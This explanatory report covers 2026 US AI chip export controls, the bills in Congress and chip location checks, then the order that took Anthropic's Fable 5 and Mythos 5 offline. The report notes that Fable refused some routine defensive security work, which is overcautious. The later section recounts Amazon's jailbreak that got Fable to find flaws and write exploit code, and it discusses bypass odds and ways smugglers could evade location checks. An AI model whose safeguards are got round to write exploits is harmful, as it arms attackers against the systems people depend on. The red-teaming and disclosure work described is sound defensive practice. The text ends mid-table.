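The five governments have reason to complain about the burden on their own companies. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which drew protests for its strictness, would have given each of them a basic allowance of chips. The new rule has no comparable allowance, and a local company in Singapore or Brazil needs a license for any advanced chip even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

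Companies and governments can make these arguments to BIS until January 19, but BIS may not make the final decision, since the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations found this astonishing, telling Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A company that wants a higher threshold may therefore have to persuade Treasury as well as BIS. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics, but the later statement about who wrote it gave Commerce less of the credit.

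In Congress, supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule but did not consider the issue settled. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had exploited such loopholes for years. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would address remote access in the statute itself.

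Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Texas. A Chinese laboratory that needs a license to use 758 H200s in Malaysia could therefore use far more in Texas without one. American officials could at least inspect the Texas data center without asking another government, and a court could order it to cut the laboratory off. But the chips would be just as useful there for training a model, which BIS says the rule is meant to prevent.

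## Bills in Congress to ban, condition or track chip sales

The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority under ECRA to remote use, which could close the gap that lets a Chinese laboratory rent chips in Texas without a license. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law.

Three other bills deal with chip sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the best chips to China and make BIS notify Congress before it licenses others. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. As of December 9, 2026, two of the four bills were part of the House's final version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls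 put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (House); Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren (Senate) | In the final defense bill, with an 18-month ban |
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster (House); Tom Cotton (Senate) | In the final defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren (Senate) | Passed the Senate in October 2025 within last year's defense bill, then dropped |
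| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler (House) | Passed the House; the defense bill has some language on the same subject |

### The route through the defense bill

Sponsors like to attach other measures to the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A president who objects to the chip provisions would have to veto the whole bill, including military pay. Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that this time he may have to bargain.

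The armed services committees approved their versions of the NDAA in June, by 44 to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, MeriTalk reported. In July the bill's Senate managers added three chip bills to a package of amendments, according to a news report reposted by Sen. Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). One of them, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment. Senate Democrats then blocked debate on the NDAA because of its cost and the war with Iran.

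The chip bills still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave it on December 3, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Jensen Huang. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was Scott's first sign of support.

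The Megaspeed affair probably made the difference. At the hearing, Huang told Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In closed-door testimony two days earlier, he had left it unclear whether he meant Nvidia's chips. The Business Times also refers to a federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China.

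### A ban on the best chips

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. His six original cosponsors were all Republicans. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, with one member voting present. The Senate version followed on April 30, 2026, with three sponsors from each party.

The House text, *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), borrows its procedure from the review of arms sales. BIS would have to send Congress each license application for an advanced chip bound for China at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution, which would get priority in both chambers. The president could veto the resolution, though, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against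 sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed them all.

The Senate text, *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), keeps the 30-day notice, drops the vote and adds a ban. It divides chips into two classes:

- "Covered" chips include everything above the present 3A090 thresholds, as well as chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth test would catch the H20, which reaches 4,000 gigabytes per second. BIS could license these chips after notifying Congress.
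- "Restricted" chips have a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of 21 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS would have to refuse every application to sell these chips to a Chinese company, with no end date.

The H200 stays just under both limits for restricted chips. Its TPP is about 15,800 and its silicon measures 814 square millimeters:

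15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 TPP, is far over the limit. The bill would therefore write into law the line that the January rule draws between the H200 and Blackwell. It would also restrict any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a weaker Blackwell for China and sell it under the higher limit. In August 2025, Trump had suggested allowing such a chip.

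Both texts exclude chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers. Nvidia could therefore argue that the bill does not cover the RTX PRO 5500, the workstation card that Chinese internet companies ordered by the million, even if its customers install the card in data centers.

Both texts would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy on the AI race. Any of the nearly 880,000 approved chips that Nvidia and AMD had not yet shipped would need new approval.

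The version in the defense bill is milder. Its ban on the best chips lasts 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, July 2026) lists the main provisions but does not include the canceled licenses or the freeze. Faisal writes that Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for less advanced chips. Banks's summary mentions only that Commerce must certify certain facts to Congress before approving those licenses. Congress can always pass a law against a sale, so the practical difference is whether a resolution gets a guaranteed vote.

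The certification has also become easier to sign. The April text requires BIS to certify that the government has "no information" that the buyer has ever supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. An official would struggle to sign that for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list. Under the version in Banks's July summary, BIS would only have to certify that the sale does not violate "existing end user or use controls". Tencent may well qualify, since BIS has already approved sales to it under those controls.

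Supporters argue that China should not get the chips that matter most for military AI. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, backs the Senate bill, including its faster exports to allies. Some critics of the H200 sales want to go further, including Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the Tencent approvals. According to Lawfare, he thinks Washington should ban exports of all AI chips to China.

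Opponents reply that such limits would damage American chipmakers. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, made this argument in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which called for a defense bill without the chip provisions. Nvidia argues that Huawei gains any sales American companies are not allowed to make. This is hard to believe for the best chips in the short run, because Washington already refuses to license Blackwell for China and the ban would take away no current sales. Nvidia would lose the chance to win a better decision from the president later, as it did with the H20 and the H200.

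### Priority for American buyers

Banks and Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, when American companies were complaining of long waits for chips. The text in the Congressional Record (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have prohibited chipmakers from giving buyers in countries such as China priority over Americans. It also declared as policy that the Commerce Department should deny export licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and restrict exports of less advanced chips to countries such as China while Americans were still waiting for the same chips.

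Read literally, the first policy would have ruled out the H200 before Trump allowed it. But the policy was a declaration, so the department would have had more room to depart from it than from a direct order to refuse a license.

The Senate voted 77 to 20 in October 2025 to pass the measure as part of that year's defense bill. Nvidia responded that its exports were not depriving any American customer of chips, and that the bill would restrict competition in many ordinary uses of computing. With White House backing, the company led a lobbying effort that got the measure removed from the final bill, according to The Business Times.

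Nvidia's victory was partial, because the H200 rule of January 2026 includes protections for American buyers that resemble the bill's core principles. Banks's office says the rule adopted those principles, but BIS can remove the protections at any time.

### Checking where a chip is

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it.

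One way to do this relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key in each chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server also times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

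maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

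The method is imprecise when the server is far away or the network is slow. An answer after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometers, which includes both Johor and Shanghai. The checker therefore needs servers near most of the places where chips are supposed to be. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Under the formula, the whole exchange would have to take no more than about a fifth of a millisecond to achieve that accuracy, including any signing time the checker can't subtract. An accuracy of 20 miles is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between neighboring data centers.

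Smugglers have two obvious ways around location checks. They can take a chip offline, and the checker can't tell whether it was smuggled or just broke. BIS would need a rule for how long a chip can stay offline before someone has to investigate. Smugglers could also try to extract the chip's key and use it on a machine in Malaysia that responds in place of the chip in China. That is difficult with well-designed hardware, but a server full of advanced chips costs enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

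Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers could have passed every check while serving Alibaba, and only chips that had left those sites would have raised the question of diversion. The checks are still a clear improvement on occasional inspections, because a chip moved the day after an inspector leaves will soon fail a location check.

Nvidia has objected that tracking would make its chips less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building hidden controls into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The objection is strongest against a kill switch, because anyone who gained control of it could disable data centers around the world. A location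 check in which the chip only signs a number and sends it back doesn't need that ability, but it still adds some risk. Its software can have flaws, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would interest any intelligence service.

Companies may not have to add anything to the chips, because a July 2025 draft by the U.S. Congress defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic inspections and written certifications from an American company. Faisal also describes the measure in the defense bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Leaving the chips unchanged answers most of the security objection, but it means relying on paperwork, which smugglers already falsify. The draft also presents tracking as a benefit for exporters, because the U.S. government could allow larger shipments to more countries if it knew where the chips were.

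Nvidia has since adopted a form of tracking. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays and operating data that the servers report, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That coverage is still small, since Megaspeed's largest recorded orders alone came to about 70,000. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

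The announcement makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that location checks are unworkable or inherently unsafe. But Nvidia can drop its own requirement and decides which customers it covers.

### Authority over remote use

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, wherever the item is. Supporters say a Chinese laboratory gains the same ability to train models whether it buys chips or rents them. Section 744.24, the November rule on rented chips, already applies this logic abroad. The new statutory power could also cover data centers in the United States, and it would give BIS a firmer legal basis if a court questioned the November rule. It might also cover AI models offered online, depending on how BIS used it.

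Cloud companies have the most to lose. They would have to identify foreign customers and perhaps obtain licenses to serve them, and some of those customers would move to providers in other countries. An American cloud company might accept a narrow rule against large Chinese laboratories but still object to a power that covers any foreign user.

The Business Times does not list the act itself among the bills in the defense bill. But Faisal reports that the AI OVERWATCH provisions include language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. As described, that language overlaps with section 744.24 and does not close the Texas gap.

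### Who lobbied for what

The chip designers and their largest American customers disagree about these bills. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both chipmakers were urging the administration in September to strip or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, consistent with Anthropic's general position on chip exports. Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that it also supported the act, according to press reports in November 2025. All three companies need large numbers of AI chips, so a rule that put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones would have helped them directly.

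Cloud companies had another reason to like the AI OVERWATCH Act, because as introduced it would let a "trusted United States person" send its own chips to most countries without a license. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries such as China to 10% and meet security standards. Amazon and Microsoft could probably qualify, but their foreign competitors could not. The exemption covers two older sections of the EAR but not section 744.24, so a trusted company could still need a license to serve large Chinese customers abroad.

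The MATCH Act has different opponents from the other bills because it concerns the machines that make chips. It would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier text would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the bill to allow it with American permission. The bill may affect Huawei's output more than the others would, because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, depends on foreign machines and needs to keep them running.

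At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill. Lobbying disclosures could not fully confirm this accusation, because companies report their total federal lobbying costs each quarter and list the bills they discussed, but don't have to say how much they spent on each one. The total would also leave out much of Nvidia's influence, since Huang can call the president. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump phoned Huang twice during the eleven days Huang was out of the office.

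### What a statute would change

Presidents have repeatedly changed chip policy without Congress, as with the AI Diffusion Rule and the controls on the H20 and H200 chips. Supporters of a law say that Chinese buyers, American companies and allied governments cannot plan around a policy that one person can reverse, and that a president may trade away a security measure for a commercial deal.

But even the stricter Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have prevented few of these reversals. It doesn't deal with most of the countries that the AI Diffusion Rule covered. The H20 and H200 would have been covered chips, which BIS can license, so Trump could have allowed both, although BIS would have had to sign the certifications and wait 30 days.

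With those steps in place, BIS would have had trouble certifying sales to Tencent, and Congress would have seen each proposed license before approval instead of learning in November 2026 about the companies with empty offices. Publicity might have embarrassed the administration into refusing some sales, but the notice goes to two committees, which might keep it confidential.

The defense bill would most clearly change the rules for Blackwell. The president could currently allow its sale as quickly as he allowed the H200's, but the bill would prevent him from doing so for 18 months. If that period begins when he signs the bill this December, it will end in June 2028, before his term ends in January 2029. He could then approve sales, but by then Blackwell will be an old chip and Chinese laboratories may want its successors more.

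A statute would also depend on BIS to enforce it, and BIS never applied the AI Diffusion Rule. If the agency licensed a banned chip, a competitor or advocacy group would probably struggle to sue because ECRA limits court challenges. Congress would have to respond with hearings, subpoenas and control of the agency's budget. The Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

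The industry's best argument against fixing limits in law is that chips change faster than Congress can amend statutes. BIS had to replace its first chip thresholds after a year because Nvidia had designed around them. The Senate bill would bar BIS from adjusting its technical definitions until 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress. BIS could still add stricter license requirements under its ordinary authority, so the delay would mostly prevent it from loosening the limits. The sponsors want this, but it could leave American companies unable to sell chips that Chinese factories can already match.

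The 18-month limit reduces that risk by making Congress decide again. It also gives Nvidia another chance to defeat the ban, since supporters would have to pass an extension before mid-2028, probably in the next defense bill.

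## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The chip bills would make the executive branch wait before loosening an export control, but it can impose one without waiting. On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

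Lutnick withdrew the controls 18 days later. The two models came back by different routes:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to a small group of trusted organizations |
| June 12 | Offline for all users | Offline for all users |
| June 26 | Still offline | License requirement lifted for more than 100 US organizations |
| June 30 | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
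| July 1 | Available worldwide | Available to approved US organizations |

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model in April but kept it from the general public because of its hacking skills. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model can find unknown software flaws and combine several into a working attack without human help. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to 12 technology and financial firms so they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. It later added about 40 American companies, then 111 organizations approved by the administration, many of them abroad, and then about 50 more. The total is about 213, close to the roughly 200 members SC Media reports.

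Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released together on June 9, share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

Classifiers have difficulty policing cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and to allow harmless uses, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic would like to permit most of these but blocks many as a safety margin, which it made wider for Fable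 than for any earlier model.

The case for releasing Fable therefore rested on its safeguards. Anyone who got past all of them would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. Instead, it tried to ensure that a jailbreak would either unlock very little or take a lot of resources to find. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks.

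Anthropic says that its own teams and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports from Fable's own documentation that the British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, autonomous tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if the method worked only on some kinds of request, but the institute's speed suggests that skilled attackers could find a weakness quickly.

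### The executive order of June 2

A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had rejected an earlier draft hours before its planned signing on May 21, reportedly because his adviser David Sacks had concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the signed text a scaled-back version.

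The order requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose with officials. The order also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not allow its section on frontier models to be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

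Ten days later, Anthropic needed a license. This did not formally contradict the executive order, because Lutnick acted under ECRA and the order's limit applies only to its own section. But a company reading the executive order in early June could hardly have expected a license requirement.

Officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The order's text gives little support for the accusation. It makes participation voluntary, and it gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. A 30-day review ending on June 9 would have had to start on May 10, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, and no official has publicly explained what that approval covered. The complaint makes more sense if officials meant that Anthropic had not cooperated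 in the spirit of the order once they raised the alarm.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable in the days after its release and found a way around some of its safeguards, which Amazon reported to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy called Bessent the same day and also told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, as Herrera and Nolan report.

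Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies gave similar warnings.

On June 12 officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. The two sides describe that day differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier indication that officials saw Fable's export as a security threat, and that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. White House officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to work with them, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bessent reportedly told Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

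These accounts are compatible, since the 90-minute deadline could have come after several hours of calls. Sources disagree, however, about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company at first said the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. But *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

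Quartz (2026) reports that Trump personally authorized the controls. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The law he relied on was untested for this purpose, and export specialists immediately questioned whether it covers models that customers use over a network.

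The order restricted foreign nationals' access to the models, so Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans. But the controls took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the restriction also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic and its large American customers would have had to keep the models from their own foreign engineers. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

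### What the jailbreak produced

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials took this as proof that the safeguards had failed on a model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that the results were minor because much weaker models could produce them.

Anthropic tested this claim and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so an American license requirement on Fable could not have kept this particular ability from users in China.

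Anthropic was a party to the dispute. Its product was offline, and it planned to sell shares to the public. It didn't publish the prompts or how often each model succeeded. The closest thing to an outside check came from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty program, which pays people to report flaws. Before the government imposed the controls, Anthropic showed Moussouris the paper and asked for an assessment. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with some new code. Finding a published flaw is weak evidence that a model can find an unknown one, because descriptions of published flaws may be in its training data. Moussouris supported Anthropic's position in an open letter, but specializes in judging such reports.

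Anthropic's account became somewhat less favorable to the company over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, 2026, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. On June 30, Anthropic mentioned the exploit demonstration and called the behavior a "borderline case" for its safeguards, but still described it as routine defensive work. That description fits the work on flaws better than it fits the exploit. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable should block, and says that it blocks automatic exploit generation. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* also points out that the safeguards were supposed to stop the use in question.

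The comparison tests don't show what else the technique could have made the model do. A jailbreak that gets a model to find easy flaws may also get it to find hard ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. To check this, an outsider would need to try the technique on difficult targets with both Fable and a weaker model, and nobody has published such a test.

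The government's best-placed testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its findings and may not have been free to, because National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had reportedly told it to stop releasing its evaluations (Patricia Miller, *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026).

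If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter, which is awkward for the department. Amazon's finding could still have been serious, because even the strongest safeguards in the industry can have a significant gap.

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the specific results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Officials may have had other evidence, but they have not released any.

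### The case for acting fast

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without safeguards, and then a credible partner reported that the safeguards had failed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of national security risk that would lead governments to intervene with other technologies.

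Officials also had to decide before anyone could know how far the jailbreak reached. A company can switch a hosted model back on, but an attacker who has used it to find serious flaws will still know about them after the developer repairs the safeguards. If there is a modest chance of attacks on banks or hospitals, taking one model offline for a few weeks may seem reasonable.

Some officials had already lost trust in Anthropic over Mythos. The White House says Anthropic gave access to the model to an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order. The Washington Post reported that the organization was a South Korean telecommunications firm among the roughly 50 later additions to Glasswing. Other accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source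 close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that suspicions of access by a China-linked group were part of the reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan, summarizing the Post's reporting, write that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, and a flaw in those would have been a poor reason to take Mythos from trusted partners, who had fewer safeguards to begin with. Amazon's warning may have influenced when the order was issued more than which models it covered.

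Still, the need for speed does not explain why officials chose this form of order. The improved classifier that resolved the dispute took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could not have tested and released a fix within the 90-minute deadline. Its only quick option was to withdraw a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests for a few days while CAISI examined the report. It is not publicly known whether they proposed anything like this during the calls.

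The shutdown also weakened security by taking Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, while attackers using other models could keep working.

### How access came back

The next day, Lutnick and Cairncross began negotiating on calls with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck. On Monday, June 15, senior technical staff went to the Commerce Department. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security researchers say no company knows how to build them.

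On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covers the foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organizations, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that their names were not public.

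The exemption solved the problem that had forced the shutdown. Anthropic no longer had to establish each person's nationality, only whether they worked for a listed organization. This also explains why Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would use it, whereas Fable 5 was meant for anyone with an account, so its safety depended on the safeguards still in dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the second letter contained no exemptions for Fable.

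The June 26 letter did not restore access for foreign members of Glasswing. Some of them were companies in allied countries that had used the earlier Mythos model to secure their systems, and Axios reported that the loss of access had set back allies' cyber defenses.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. He wrote on X that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and that neither needed a license any longer, Miller reported. Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to American organizations while it worked with the government on access for others in the United States and abroad. Because a license was no longer required, this limit rested on Anthropic's cooperation with the government rather than on the June order.

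In another post, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The phrase suggests a licensing system, but the president's June 2 order stated that it did not authorize one.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, but that number is not in Anthropic's announcement. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

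A failure rate of up to 1% matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that exactly 1% of attempts get through and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company's monitoring may also detect someone who makes 100 blocked requests. But the figure covers only one known technique, and a determined attacker would look for another.

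The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work, so some of the settlement's burden falls on the people the safeguards should help.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
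- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for independent testing and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic's concessions were smaller than the shutdown might suggest. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and already supported common rules for the industry. It did not promise a fixed number of days of early access. The government gave up more on the central technical question. It had reportedly wanted safeguards that could not be bypassed, but it accepted an improved defense against one bypass.

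Anthropic had other reasons to settle quickly. It was preparing to go public, and investors would have had to consider that the government could take its best products offline. Bove describes the result as a fragile truce. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

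Anthropic also opened a channel through which anyone can report a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds it more transparent than usual, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can report the same flaw to other developers. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the program does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

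### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has begun drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (only informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. CNAS had proposed a similar scale on June 26, a few days earlier:

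| Anthropic's axis | What earns a high score | Closest axis in CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
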